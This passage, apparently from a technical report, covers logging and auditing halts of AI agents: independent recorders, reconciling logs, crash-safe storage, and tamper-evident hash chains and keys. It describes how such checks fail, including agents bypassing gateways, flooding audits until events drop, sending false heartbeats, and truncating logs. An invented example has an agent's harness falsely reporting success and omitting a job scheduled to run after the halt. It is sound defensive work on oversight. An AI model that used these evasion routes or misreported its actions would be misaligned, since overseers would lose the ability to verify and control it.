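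Under the proof, a firm verdict against the claim requires less evidence than one in its favor. One halt order that the agent demonstrably ignored is enough to contradict the claim. To support it, an auditor needs an outside record that would have shown any ignored order, so in practice the second writer must be the only route by which orders can reach the agent.

### Six places for a second writer

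A **model gateway** is a proxy between the harness and the model, like the one in *Hearsay*. For a halt, it shows the time of the last request and any requests that came after the order to stop. It doesn't show whether a command is still running. It also works only if the harness has no other route to the model. Dai and colleagues ran each harness in an isolated network whose only exit was the proxy, and no outside connection succeeded in 84 runs.

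**Tool gateway.** *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway on a separate machine that decides whether to allow each tool call and logs the decision. In tests with two agent runtimes that still had their own shell, file and web tools, the model used those tools and never consulted the gateway. By default, the gateway only permits or refuses calls and the harness carries them out, so the gateway's log shows that a call was allowed, not that it happened. *Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions* (Munoz, 2026), a vendor's draft standard, pairs a signed permit for the exact request with a closing record of the request as sent. A permit without a closing record would then indicate that the halt may have come between the two.

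A tool log needs the arguments of each call as well as the tool's name. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of a log that records a database call without the query or the data returned, so nobody could reconstruct the action. The service that receives a call can help record these details. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026), a draft that expired in November, proposes that each service record the request as it arrived instead of relying on the agent's account of it.

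The authorization server issues the digital permissions, or grants, that an agent needs to act, and its log shows who approved what and when. In Kuehlewind and Birkholz's scheme the records include revocations, which would make the server especially useful when an operator halts an agent by withdrawing its permissions. The server doesn't record what the agent did with a grant, or whether the agent's processes kept running after the permissions were withdrawn. In one of Zhao's cases, the agent logs that a user confirmed an email in its chat window, but the server has no matching grant, so the email broke the firm's policy. Permission to resume after a halt should also be checked against the server's grants.

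**Operating-system audit.** In *AgentSight*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) used eBPF, which runs small monitoring programs inside the kernel (the core of the operating system), to record the processes an agent starts, the files it opens and the connections it makes. They also captured the agent's exchanges with the model before encryption, because kernel events alone show that a program wrote a file but not why. They call the points they monitor "tamper-proof", which seems too strong, since the collecting program runs on the same machine and an administrator could stop it.

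AgentSight follows only the agent's process and its descendants, so it misses actions the agent sets up for other programs to carry out. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests such a case. An agent installed an hourly job and exited, and the system's scheduler later ran the job, which opened a connection for an attacker. Killing every child process would have left the job in place. The paper's tool labels each file the agent writes and passes the label to any program that later opens or runs the file, so it traced the job back to the original request. Bao, Liu and colleagues have not yet measured how often the labels spread too far or miss a link.

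An audit system can also lose events when there are too many. *Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation* (2023) describes how a process with ordinary user rights can produce events so fast that some audit systems discard the ones that would reveal an attack. An audit log should therefore include the number of events dropped.

A hypervisor runs virtual machines from beneath their operating systems, so it can keep recording after an intruder has taken over everything inside them. It is the best place to tell a software crash from a reset of the whole machine, because it carries out the reset. But it records disk writes, memory and network packets, which take considerable work to turn into a statement such as "the agent deleted this file". Snapshots are simpler. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) describes a test system that compares the environment before and after each run, and takes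 its evidence only from channels that agents cannot manipulate.

**Supervisor.** The person or program that issues the halt is the only writer with first-hand knowledge of the reason for it and the evidence behind it. It may also have the only record of dismissed alerts. It has much less information about halts it didn't order, and may detect only that the heartbeats have stopped. Because a supervisor is also a party to the event, its log alone is hearsay in the same sense as the harness's. A monitor that stopped the wrong agent, for example, would have to report its own error.

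Being able to edit the harness's log doesn't help an agent defeat any of these writers, as long as they keep their records elsewhere. The table shows how adversaries with less or more access than that agent might defeat them.

| Second writer | An agent limited to its tools | An administrator on the agent's machine |
|---|---|---|
| Model gateway | Cannot avoid it if it is the only route to the model | Can send false tool results through it |
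| Tool gateway | Can bypass it through any built-in tools left on | Can act directly on the machine |
| Authorization server | Can take actions that need no grant | Can steal tokens and act under another name |
| Operating-system audit | May flood it until it drops events | Can switch it off |
| Hypervisor | Has no easy route to it | Must first break out of the virtual machine |
| Supervisor | Can mislead it with false explanations | Can send it false heartbeats |

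An operator that runs all six can defeat them, except for copies held by someone else, such as the model provider or an outside service.

The most useful combination for recording a halt is probably the supervisor's record of the order and a hypervisor's or operating system's record of processes ending. Together they show who stopped the agent and whether the stop worked. A model gateway is easier to install, but it establishes neither.

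### Reconciling three records of one halt

Suppose the investigator of the invented halt from the previous section can now compare the harness's log, the monitor's halt record and a process log. The host machine's operating system writes the process log and immediately sends it to a different team's server. The agent never had administrator rights on the host.

The investigator first writes down the claim and the rule for deciding it, as Zhao recommends, so that nobody can adjust either to fit the evidence. The claim is that by 14:02:12 the monitor's order had ended everything the agent had started. Any later action by the agent or its programs would contradict it. Next, the investigator matches entries in the harness's log with those in the outside records by process number and action number, using times only where there is no shared number. Every entry in either set should have a counterpart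 in the other.

| Event | Harness's log | Monitor's record | Host's process log | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The stop | "Task complete", 14:02:09.310 | Order at 14:02:09.120 | Kill signal from the monitor's account, 14:02:09.388 | The monitor stopped the agent |
| Upload of a 240 MB archive | "Succeeded", 14:02:09.305 | 66 MB sent | Upload process killed at 14:02:10.604 | The harness's entry is false |
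| Scheduled job | No entry | No entry | Agent creates the job at 14:01:31; it runs at 15:00:00 | The harness omitted an action |
| Second connection to the same address, 14:02:03 | No entry | 2 MB sent | 310 events dropped in that second | Undecidable: sender unknown |

The harness's log passes its own hash check throughout. The reverse comparison reveals the false success, and the forward comparison reveals the job. These comparisons don't need precisely synchronized clocks, because the upload process was still running more than a second after the harness logged the upload as successful, and both times come from the same machine.

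The investigator also has to check where the information in each record came from. The monitor took its process end times from the host's process list, so its agreement with the host doesn't independently confirm them. The evidence about the stop is better, because the monitor recorded sending the order and the host separately recorded a signal arriving.

The scheduled job contradicts the claim. The monitor's confirmation was accurate when written, because no process was active on the machines it checked, but it didn't cover work scheduled to start later. The two people who refused permission to resume at 15:10 had reviewed only the monitor's entries and its network capture. Their refusal covered the upload, and they had no reason to know about a job run ten minutes earlier.

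The last row is unresolved. The harness may have omitted the connection, or another program on the host may have made it. Zhao advises auditors to report which missing record would have settled such a question. In this case, that record is the host's dropped events.

### Cost, privacy and compromise

Computing overhead is a weak objection. In *Hearsay*, the proxy added about a millisecond to each model call. The ledger needed 1.08 times as much storage as the logs it checked. The researchers' simple version used 2.78 times as much, because two harnesses rewrote their whole log at every step and the ledger kept each copy. AgentSight slowed tasks by 2.9% on average, and AgentLoupe by 4.5–8.0%. Kodathala's gateway took at most 0.03 milliseconds to reach a decision.

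Staff time is the larger expense, because someone has to restrict the harness's network access, update the matching rules when a log format changes, and investigate false alarms. A small operator could reasonably start with a separate record of halt orders and process exits, and add model traffic later.

The privacy objection is more serious, because a model gateway collects every prompt, including anything customers type or upload. Zhao recommends that a second writer keep only the fields the decision rule needs, with limits on access and retention. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) proposes different views for different readers, so that an affected person would see only the action that involved them, the basis claimed for it, who was responsible and what remedy exists. For a halt, the essential fields are orders, process numbers, exit codes and times, which contain little personal data.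 An operator that also needs to reconcile messages could store only their fingerprints, which are enough to reveal a missing or altered message.

Second writers can be compromised. In March 2026 attackers published two malicious releases of LiteLLM, software that companies use as a model gateway, apparently after an earlier compromise of the security scanner Trivy exposed a token, according to an advisory circulated by Openwall (2026). The code stole credentials and installed a backdoor. Kodathala cites an estimate of about 47,000 downloads in three hours. Customers who ran the official container image were not affected, because it used specific, unchanging versions of its components, according to the company's statement in METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*. An attacker with a backdoor on a gateway could presumably have rewritten its logs too.

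A gateway that holds credentials and carries all of an agent's traffic is attractive to attackers, so the second writer should have as little power as possible. It needs permission to observe and add entries, but it should not hold keys to the agent's tools. It also needs its own login. In the early *Hearsay* runs, the harness inherited the login for the ledger's database and could have added entries in the second writer's name. None of the harnesses did, and the researchers gave the two writers separate logins for later tests. Keeping copies of the ledger's log head with outside parties limits what an intruder can rewrite afterwards.

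If two records disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. A third record can often settle it, provided that no single intruder or employer controls two of the three. Kuehlewind and Birkholz warn of collusion when one host runs both the agent and its recorder. Some operators will be unable to arrange full independence. *When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends that they state who checked the record, how separate that checker is from the agent, what assumptions the two share, and what risk remains.

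## Getting the record onto storage before a crash

A second writer is useful only if its entries survive the halt. A new entry is at first held only in memory, and a halt often comes with a killed process or a reboot, so the entries about the halt are the most likely to be lost.

### From memory to stable storage

When an operator orders an agent to stop, the logging program builds the entry in its own memory and then makes a write call. The call copies the entry into the page cache, an area of memory where the operating system keeps file contents, and returns success before anything has reached the drive. The operating system copies changed pages to the drive later, in batches. The drive may then hold them in its own cache before writing them to stable storage, which keeps data without power.

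A program that can't wait calls fsync, which sends the drive the file's changed pages and a command to write its cache to permanent storage. Programmers call this flushing. Some programs bypass the page cache, but they still need fsync to flush the drive's cache.

Where an entry has got to determines which failures can destroy it.

| Event | What it destroys | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Process killed | Entries still in the program's memory | Everything the operating system had accepted |
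| Kernel crash | The page cache as well | Usually, whatever had reached the drive |
| Power cut | The drive's cache too, unless it has backup power | Flushed entries |
| Container restarted | The program's memory | The container's files |
| Container replaced | All files inside the container, flushed or not | Files on storage outside it |

Resets of the last kind would explain the damaged transcripts of July 2026. Joshi similarly distinguishes a killed process from a power cut. His harness passes each entry to the operating system but doesn't force it to the drive, so after a power cut the log could lack a command that had already run.

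On some systems, even fsync doesn't guarantee that data has reached the disk. According to Luu's *file consistency*, a program on macOS needs to make a separate request, F_FULLFSYNC, and some drives ignore flush commands to score better in benchmarks. An operator can test for this by cutting the power while the system is writing log entries, then checking that every entry reported as saved is still there.

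### Torn writes, reordered writes and missing names

A crash during a write can leave only part of an entry on the drive (a torn write). If the file system records the file's new length before the data arrives, a crash can also leave garbage at the end of the log. Writes can reach the drive out of order, so if the stop command and its confirmation are in different files, a crash may preserve the confirmation and lose the command.

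Flushing a new log file does not guarantee that its name reaches the drive, because the name is stored in the file's directory. After a crash, the log's contents may be on the drive with no file name pointing to them. The logging program should therefore also flush the directory whenever it creates or renames a log file.

*All File Systems Are Not Created Equal* (Pillai, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2014) reports these problems in widely used software. The researchers first recorded the disk writes of simple workloads on six Linux file systems, in 16 configurations, and rearranged those writes into states a crash could leave behind. No configuration wrote several blocks as one indivisible unit. The researchers then recorded the file operations of eleven applications, including databases and the version control system Git, built possible crash states from those operations, and checked whether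 each application recovered.

The study found 60 vulnerabilities. Of these, 25 could stop an application from opening, 12 lost data and 5 caused silent errors. Seven of the eleven applications did not keep data that users would probably expect to be safe, often because they had not flushed a directory. ZooKeeper, which coordinates groups of servers, had this fault in its log files.

The most important finding for halt records is that applications had careful ways to repair their main data but did not handle garbage in the log used for those repairs. After a crash, the database LevelDB could return an error for an entry that should not have existed.

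The total of 60 is a worst case, because the researchers assumed very little about the file system. On file systems then in use, the number ranged from 10 on the strictest setting of ext3 to 31 on Btrfs. The software has changed since 2014, but developers often dismissed the remaining vulnerabilities because common file systems did not expose them, and a later change to a file system could expose them.

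### A log format and a recovery procedure

A simple format lets the recovery program tell a complete entry from a torn one:

```
length | sequence number | payload | checksum
```

The length shows where the entry ends, and the payload holds the fields of the halt record. The checksum is a short number calculated from the other three parts. Random data passes a 32-bit checksum about once in four billion tries. The checksum doesn't protect against deliberate edits, and neither does a hash stored beside the log.

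The writer takes five steps:

1. Create the log file, then flush the file and its directory. This happens once per file.
2. Build the entry in memory with the next sequence number and its checksum.
3. Append the entry, and check that the operating system accepted every byte.
4. Flush the file, and check that fsync returned success.
5. Acknowledge the entry, which means telling the program that sent it that it is saved.

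After a restart, the recovery program works as follows:

1. Copy the whole log file to a new file, flush the copy and its directory, and leave the original alone.
2. Read the first length in the copy. Reject it if it is zero, larger than the permitted maximum, or runs past the end of the file.
3. Check the entry's checksum, and check that its sequence number is one higher than the last.
4. Move to the next entry and repeat until a check fails or the file ends. The last entry that passed is the last valid one.
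5. Search any remaining bytes for further valid entries. If there are some, the damage is in the middle of the log, and a person should examine it.
6. Start a new log file whose first entry describes the repair. Flush the file and its directory before accepting anything else.

The recovery program never changes the original file, so it can safely start again if it crashes too. Suppose a power cut tears entry 20817. The repair entry might read:

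```
Sequence number:     21817
Entry type:          log recovery
Previous file:       monitor-0093.log
Last valid entry:    20816
Bytes set aside:     212, copied to evidence store B
Hash of those bytes: SHA-256 6b0d...c94e
Later valid entries: none found
Recovered by:        log-recovery 1.4, start-up 0094
```

The numbering jumps by 1,000 because the writer may have sent entry 20817 to another machine before the crash. If the writer used that number again, two different entries would share it.

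Many programs are less careful with damaged entries. The log in *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026), a study of agents' memory, has one entry per line, and the program that reads it skips malformed lines with a warning. That is sensible for an agent's memory, where losing one line does little harm. In a halt record, the damaged line may be the order to stop, and a warning in another log is easy to lose. A deliberate crash might also have caused the damage, so the investigator needs the damaged bytes.

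### When the flush itself fails

For about 20 years, the database PostgreSQL responded to a failed fsync by trying again. The second attempt could return success without saving anything, and PostgreSQL would then delete the log entries needed to recover the data.

In *Can Applications Recover from fsync Failures?*, Rebello, Patel and colleagues (2020) made single disk writes fail under three Linux file systems, ext4, XFS and Btrfs, while a test program either changed a block or appended to a file as a log writer would. All three file systems marked the failed pages as clean, meaning already saved, so a second fsync had nothing to write. On ext4 and XFS, a program could still read the missing data from the page cache until the operating system discarded it. A logging program that reads its entry back to check it may therefore find the entry intact even though it is not on the drive. In one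 ext4 mode, the first fsync succeeded and the error appeared only at the next one.

The researchers then used a simulated file system to test five data stores, and none handled every case. Redis 5.0.7 did not check whether fsync had succeeded. LevelDB reported that it had failed to save an entry, but the entry could reappear after a restart. On a mailing list for OpenLDAP, a directory server project, someone disputed the result for the database LMDB and called the test invalid for its one-page writes. That objection doesn't affect the findings on the three file systems, which came from the real software.

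Some repairs came before the 2020 study. PostgreSQL now crashes on purpose after a failed fsync and rebuilds its data from its log, and the PostgreSQL wiki's *Fsync Errors* lists similar changes in MySQL and MongoDB. Rebello and colleagues found that the repaired PostgreSQL could still lose data in the ext4 mode with late errors. Linux also changed how it reports write errors. Before version 4.13 it might not report an error at all, and slides from the Linux Plumbers Conference noted that no documentation explained whether a program could retry. From version 4.13 it reported an error once through every open handle to the file, but never to a program that opened the file afterwards, according to a message in the developers' thread *Postgres, fsync, and OSs (specifically linux)*. A 2018 kernel change closed part of that gap. If the error has not yet been reported to any program, Linux now reports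 it to the next one that opens the file and calls fsync.

A log writer can avoid most of these problems. It should keep the file open from the first write until the flush succeeds, and keep each entry in its own memory until then. If a flush fails, it should abandon that file and write the entries it still holds to a new one, preferably on another drive, with an entry that records the failure. After a process crash, recovery may read entries that are in the page cache but never reached the drive. The flushed copy in step 1 deals with this.

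### Logging an action before it happens

In write-ahead logging, a database records each change in a log and flushes the log to storage before changing the data itself. After a crash, it reads the log and either completes or reverses any unfinished change.

The corresponding rule for an agent is to take a consequential action, such as a payment or a deletion, only after the entry announcing it is durable. *LogAct* (Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Meta around this rule. The system records the model's proposed action as an "intention" in a log on another machine. Separate checking programs add votes to the log, and another program adds a decision to commit or abort. The agent acts only after a commit, then logs the result. If the agent stops, the log shows how far it got, even if the agent's machine is lost.

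The method protects an agent less than it protects a database. Balakrishnan and colleagues note that a database change has a known form and a known way to undo it, whereas an agent may run any code. The log also can't show whether an announced action took place. *L3M* (2026), which describes another agent runtime, points out that acting on the world and recording the result are separate operations, and that a crash can come between them.

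*Nexus* (2026) reports a test of that gap in which researchers killed an agent just after an outside service had saved the third of six stages, but before the agent could record it. Without a journal of completed stages, the restarted agent repeated work, producing 18 duplicate stages across six runs. With a guarded journal, the system found a stage with an unknown result and paused until someone told it to retry.

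A pause prevents duplicates but leaves the outcome unknown. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) tested these two problems separately by injecting ten kinds of fault into an agent runtime, in 7,513 trials on each of two machines. Simple versions of the runtime repeated an action in 117 of 200 crash-and-replay trials, and the full version never did. Xu then switched off reconciliation, the step in which the runtime asks the outside service what happened. The runtime still repeated nothing, but it could not determine the outcome in any of 100 crashes. The trials reused 24 invented cases and a simulated service, so the results are weak evidence of failure rates in practice. Still, they show why a halt record should mark an unfinished action "outcome unknown" until someone has asked the service that received it.

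### How often to flush

Flushing every entry separately gives the strongest protection and the lowest speed. At 50 events a second, each flush has to finish within 20 milliseconds or the writer falls behind. Group commit reduces the load by using one flush for all the entries that have arrived since the last. With a flush every 100 milliseconds, the writer makes 10 flushes a second instead of 50, and the number of entries a crash can destroy is at most:

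50 entries per second × 0.1 seconds = 5 entries

Entries keep arriving during a flush, so if each flush takes 10 milliseconds, the number of entries at risk rises to five or six. This calculation assumes that events arrive evenly, but an agent that makes 30 calls in a tenth of a second puts all 30 entries at risk. The writer should therefore also flush whenever a set number of entries is waiting.

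Group commit works with write-ahead logging. A consequential action waits for the next shared flush to start and then for the flush itself to finish. The wait for the start averages 50 milliseconds and is at most 100. This delay would hardly slow an agent that spends several seconds on each model call.

The logger should flush the halt order to storage immediately, because the stop may take down the logging machine. Suppose someone cuts the power 20 milliseconds after the order reaches the log. If the order arrives at a random point in the 100-millisecond cycle, a scheduled flush begins in time in only one case out of five. An immediate flush that takes 5 milliseconds would save the order every time, along with any earlier entries waiting in the same file. This adds one flush per halt. The short time limit for recording an order before an emergency stop also applies to this flush. The logger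 should flush the confirmation immediately too, because it may be the last entry the machine writes.

Keeping durable records can slow a system much more than these flushes alone do. In Xu's tests on Linux, the full runtime completed about 42 operations a second, compared with 319 for the simplest version. On Windows, with an external USB drive, the rates were 3 and 21. The full version also checked permissions, sealed its evidence and made several database transactions per action, and Xu did not measure how much each contributed to the slowdown. The full version is probably fast enough for one agent waiting for a model, but it might be too slow for a large group of agents sharing one log.

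### Agents that lose their state on restart

A flushed log is still lost if it is stored in the wrong place. Mastouri, Ksontini and Barrak (2026), in *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget*, looked for this problem in 433 public agent projects built with LangGraph, a popular framework, and packaged to run in containers. Of these, 265 needed to keep data between requests, such as a conversation or the state of a run paused for a person's approval.

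An ordinary restart would erase that state in 99 of the 265 systems (37.4%), and replacing the container would erase it in 110 (41.5%). Most of the 99 had no persistent storage, but 22 had a database or similar store but did not save the agent's state there. Among 56 systems that pause for human input, 23 would lose the paused run on a restart, including any pending request for permission.

The researchers got these figures by reading code and configuration files, then tested the predictions on 12 running systems. Fourteen of 16 predicted failures occurred. In the other two cases, the software image contained safeguards that the project's files did not show. Two systems kept every test conversation through a restart but lost them all when the container was replaced, so a restart test alone is not enough.

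A log writer that saves its last entries in its shutdown code could lose them even during a routine stop. When Docker, a common container platform, stops a container, it sends a signal, waits ten seconds by default, and then kills the process. LangGraph's production server can take up to 180 seconds to finish its work, but all eight deployments of it that the researchers could assess kept Docker's ten-second limit. In three other systems, the signal never reached the application. Of 13 repairs developers made to let work finish before a stop, only two provided enough time.

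The study covered one framework and measured the agents' saved state, not their audit logs, but logs stored in the same places would disappear in the same way. The usual remedy is to put the log on a storage volume outside the container or send it to another machine, then deliberately replace the container to check whether the log is still there.

### Full disks, failed log services and last-moment storage

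A full disk can make the write or the flush fail. Logs often share a disk with the agent's own files, so an agent could fill it by accident or on purpose. Giving the log its own partition prevents this, and an alarm well before the partition is full gives someone time to act. The writer should also reserve some space for halt entries. Filling a file with zeros in advance reserves space on many file systems, but not reliably on Btrfs, which writes changed data to a new location instead of overwriting the old. A partition that nothing else uses is a safer reserve on Btrfs.

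If the log is a service on another machine, the network can also fail, so the writer needs a local queue on durable storage, with a size limit and a rule for what happens when it is full. When the connection returns, the writer should send the queued entries with their original times and sequence numbers, and add an entry recording when the outage began and ended. Otherwise an investigator may mistake entries that arrived late for ones that somebody wrote after the fact.

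Some computers can save a little information even while the kernel is crashing. Linux's pstore facility keeps the last kernel messages in reserved memory or in the machine's firmware. Reserved memory usually survives a reboot but not a power cut. The space is small, but a short version of the halt order would fit, with its event identifier, sequence number, time and type. Linux can also start a second, minimal kernel after a crash to save the contents of memory. That dump may contain log entries that never left the page cache, unless the operator has configured it to leave out file contents. It may also contain passwords and keys, so it needs tight access controls. Both methods are useful backups, but they often fail unless someone has tested them on the same hardware.

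### Whether to stop the agent when logging fails

An operator has to decide in advance what an agent may do while its log is unavailable. The argument for stopping the agent is that nobody can later investigate actions that left no record. This argument is especially strong if the agent might be an adversary, because an adversary that can keep working without a log has a reason to break it.

If an agent stops whenever it cannot save a record, an attacker can shut it down by filling a disk or blocking a network connection. A sudden stop can also do damage, such as leaving a database half moved to a new system. In Xu's tests, the full runtime would not mark an action complete without saved evidence, and when Xu made the evidence writes fail, 75 of 100 actions remained unresolved. The runtime saved that evidence only after sending the action to the outside service, so refusing to mark the action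 complete could not prevent it. Xu concludes that whether a runtime stops or proceeds should be an explicit policy choice.

A single rule for every action seems too crude. The log's condition matters most just before an action with outside effects, when waiting can still prevent an unrecorded change. A reasonable policy might look like this:

| What the agent is about to do | While the log is unavailable |
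|---|---|
| Read files or calculate inside its sandbox | Continue briefly, with entries queued up to a fixed limit |
| Change something outside the sandbox | Wait until the log works again |
| Finish or reverse a step that would be dangerous to leave half done | Proceed only if a person approved that type of step in advance, and another writer can record it |
| Obey an order to halt | Always proceed |

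The third row is the easiest to abuse, since an agent could describe almost any action as necessary for safety. The list of permitted steps should therefore be short, and the harness rather than the agent should decide whether a step is on it. Some systems will need a longer list. An agent that writes reports can wait for hours without harm, but one that controls a cooling system may need to keep running until a person takes over.

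If the queue fills or the outage lasts too long, the harness should stop the agent. That halt also needs a record, but the usual log can't accept one. The entry can go into the reserved space or to a second writer, with "log unavailable" as the trigger, along with the last sequence number the log acknowledged.

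## Making changes to past entries detectable

Someone with write access can still alter an entry after it reaches storage. The checksums used in crash recovery don't reveal such changes. Hash chains and secret keys can, although neither works against every intruder.

### Building a hash chain

A writer builds a hash chain with one formula:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the log's i-th entry, H is a cryptographic hash function, and "‖" joins two pieces of data. The writer stores the fingerprint hᵢ beside the entry. Nothing comes before the first entry, so h₀ is a fixed value, usually all zeros. The table shows a short log of the invented halt, with invented fingerprints cut to four characters.

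| i | Entry eᵢ | Stored fingerprint hᵢ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02:05, heartbeat, "uploading" | 3b7e |
| 2 | 14:02:09, order to stop, from the network monitor | c05a |
| 3 | 14:02:11, agent's processes ended | 91d4 |
| 4 | 15:10:32, permission to resume refused | 6ef2 |

To verify the log, a program starts from h₀, recomputes each fingerprint and compares it with the stored one.

Suppose someone edits entry 2 so that the order seems to come from an operator. The recomputed fingerprint is now 7a19 and the stored one is c05a, so the check fails at entry 2. If the editor also replaces c05a with 7a19, the check fails at entry 3 instead, because H(7a19 ‖ e₃) does not match the stored fingerprint, 91d4.

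Deleting or reordering entries also breaks the links. If someone deletes entry 3, entry 4 follows c05a, and H(c05a ‖ e₄) is not 6ef2. If someone swaps entries 2 and 3, the check fails at entry 3, which now follows 3b7e instead of c05a.

### Rewriting and truncation

A plain hash chain doesn't reveal edits by an intruder who also replaces the hashes. After editing entry 2, the intruder can recompute h₂, h₃ and h₄ and store the new values, and the false log will pass verification. A laptop could do the same for a million entries in seconds.

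An intruder can truncate the log without calculating anything. If the intruder removes entries 3 and 4, the log is exactly as it was at 14:02:09, when it was valid. *BioFirewall* (Mahaboob Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026), which describes a program that screens AI-generated plans for editing genomes, states the general rule that "every prefix of a valid chain is itself a valid chain". A reader of the shortened log would find an order to stop with no confirmation, and might conclude that the stop had failed.

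A reader can detect both changes with the original log head, 6ef2, and the entry count, if both come from an independent source. The BioFirewall verifier accepts these two values, but its developers don't run an outside store to hold them. Without one, they write, the chain detects accidental damage and tampering by unprivileged users, but not a rewrite by someone who controls both the log and the verifier.

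### Keys that change after every entry

A keyed chain adds an authentication code, or tag, to each entry:

tᵢ = MAC(K, hᵢ)

An intruder who can write to the file but doesn't have the key K can no longer rewrite entries and have the log pass verification. The intruder can still delete entries from the end, because the tags on the remaining entries are genuine. The larger problem is that the writer needs K to compute tags, so an intruder who takes over the writer's machine can read the key and forge tags for the whole log.

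The remedy is to change the key after every entry and erase the old one:

Kᵢ₊₁ = H(Kᵢ)

The writer creates tag tᵢ with Kᵢ, hashes Kᵢ to get Kᵢ₊₁, and then destroys Kᵢ. A hash function is impractical to reverse, so nobody can work out an earlier key from the current one. The investigator has a copy of the first key, K₁, on another machine and can compute all the others from it.

This gives the log forward integrity, meaning that someone who seizes the machine now can't alter earlier entries without detection. Bellare and Yee applied the idea to audit logs in a 1997 report, then gave a general theory of such keys in *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (2001). *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) combined changing keys with a hash chain in a complete logging scheme.

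Suppose an intruder takes over just after entry 3, when the machine holds only K₄. From entry 4 onwards, the intruder can write anything and give it a valid tag. The intruder can also delete earlier entries, but can't make new tags for them. Truncation also becomes harder to hide. If the intruder cuts the log after entry 2, the next entry needs a tag made with K₃, which no longer exists on the machine. The intruder can leave the log short and hope that readers blame a crash, but can't add entries with valid tags from that point.

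waxseal, an open-source logging library for AI agents, adds a check for this. If a log has only two entries and the key file beside it already holds K₄, at least one entry is missing. The intruder can't put K₃ in the file to make the numbers match.

Schneier and Kelsey also deal with someone who deletes the entire log and denies that it existed. When the log starts, the logging machine sends the first key to a trusted machine, which then has a record that the log exists. An orderly shutdown adds a closing entry and destroys the last key. After that, cutting entries from the end of the log removes the closing entry, and an intruder can't forge a new one. A crash leaves no closing entry, so this protection is missing for some of the halts that most need investigation.

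The scheme also depends on erasing old keys, which is hard. Virtual-machine snapshots, backups and crash dumps can contain copies of them, and according to the waxseal documentation, a Python program can't reliably clear a key from memory. An intruder who arrives between the writing of an entry and the erasure of its key can still forge that entry.

The writer should also save the entry and tag to stable storage before it erases the key. Otherwise, a crash could leave a halt order that nobody can ever authenticate. A crash after saving may leave one old key on the drive, but that exposes only one entry.

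### Why the last tag is not enough

A reader has to check every tag. In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, an auditor could send only the last fingerprint and its tag to the trusted machine. They reasoned that a valid tag on the newest fingerprint authenticates everything before it. Ma and Tsudik (2008), in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, describe how this fails after a break-in:

1. The intruder takes over after entry 3 and obtains K₄.
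2. The intruder edits entry 2 and recomputes h₂ and h₃, but leaves the old tags t₂ and t₃ in place.
3. The machine writes entry 4, and the intruder uses K₄ to make a valid tag for the new h₄.
4. The auditor sends h₄ and t₄ to the trusted machine, which finds that they match.

The old tag t₂ doesn't match the new h₂, so checking all four tags exposes the edit. In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, the trusted machine would do this only once it received the whole log, which could be much later. An investigator who relied on the quick check in the meantime would be working from a false record.

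### Signatures that outsiders can check

Because these tags use a symmetric key, the investigator who checks them with K₁ could also forge them, and so could the operator, whose software generated K₁. Matching tags alone therefore give a regulator little reason to trust the log.

If the writer signs each fingerprint instead, outsiders can check the log with only the public key, which can't be used to forge entries. In a message quoted in *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006), Kelsey wrote that Jason Holt had made such logs far more practical by extending Kelsey's scheme to digital signatures. He added that the logs work only if the logging machine is trustworthy when it writes an entry.

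The agent must not be able to access the signing key. If the harness signs its own log and the agent takes over the harness, the agent can rewrite the log and sign the new version. The BioFirewall release takes a common shortcut. During installation, it generates a secret key for authenticating its approvals and stores that key in the same process as the screening program. The developers say this default isn't fit for real use. Each approval made this way contains a marker that nobody can remove without breaking the code, so a recipient can reject the approval.

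For real deployments, Mahaboob Ali and colleagues recommend keeping the key in a managed secret store or a hardware security module, a device that uses a key without releasing it. They also recommend a separate signing service and verification by a party that can't sign. An intruder who controls the writer could still get the service to sign false entries. The service should keep the last sequence number it signed and refuse to sign a second entry with the same number, so that the intruder could add false entries but couldn't replace old ones.

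Despite these measures, an operator that runs the signing service itself can sign a second version of the log at any time, unless an outsider already has a copy of the log head.

### One running tag for the whole log

Ma and Tsudik's answer to truncation is forward-secure sequential aggregate authentication, in which the writer maintains a single tag for the whole log. A simple version with secret keys works like this:

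aᵢ = H(aᵢ₋₁ ‖ MAC(Kᵢ, eᵢ))

After each entry, the writer replaces the old aggregate with the new one and erases the key. Once the log has four entries, the machine holds only a₄. An intruder who wanted to pass off the first two entries as the whole log would need a₂, which the writer has overwritten. Recomputing a₂ would require K₁ and K₂, which the writer has also erased. The intruder can add entries from a₄ onward or destroy the log, but can't shorten it without being detected.

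Public-key versions let outsiders check the aggregate. Researchers have since found attacks on some schemes in this family, so anyone adopting one should first check for reported attacks on it.

Aggregation makes a damaged log much harder to use, because one altered byte makes the whole log fail verification without showing where the damage is. Storing the individual tags as well would help locate the damage, but anyone could then combine the first two tags into a valid aggregate for a shorter log. Ma and Tsudik extended their schemes to prevent this.

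An intruder who finds a backup made after entry 2 can also restore the shorter log, because the backup contains a₂. A crash while the writer is replacing the aggregate could make every entry unverifiable, so the writer should save the new aggregate before deleting the old one, even though both then exist for a moment. For halt records, separate tags plus an outside copy of the log head are probably easier to manage.

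### Sealing in the systemd journal

Forward integrity is already available on most Linux machines. The logging service journald, part of systemd, has offered it since 2012 under the name "sealing", and an administrator turns it on by generating keys. *Security Analysis of Forward Secure Log Sealing in Journald* (Dörre and Ottenhues, 2025) examines how well it works.

By default, journald changes its key every 15 minutes instead of after every entry. At the end of each period, it adds a seal, an authentication code covering the entries since the last seal, and then erases the key. The administrator stores the verification key on another computer. The key generator lets the verifier compute the key for any period directly, without first computing all the earlier ones.

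A fifteen-minute key period can cover an entire halt. If one period ran from 14:00 to 14:15, an intruder who took over at 14:10 would have the key for the whole halt in the invented example, from the upload to the confirmation that the processes had ended.

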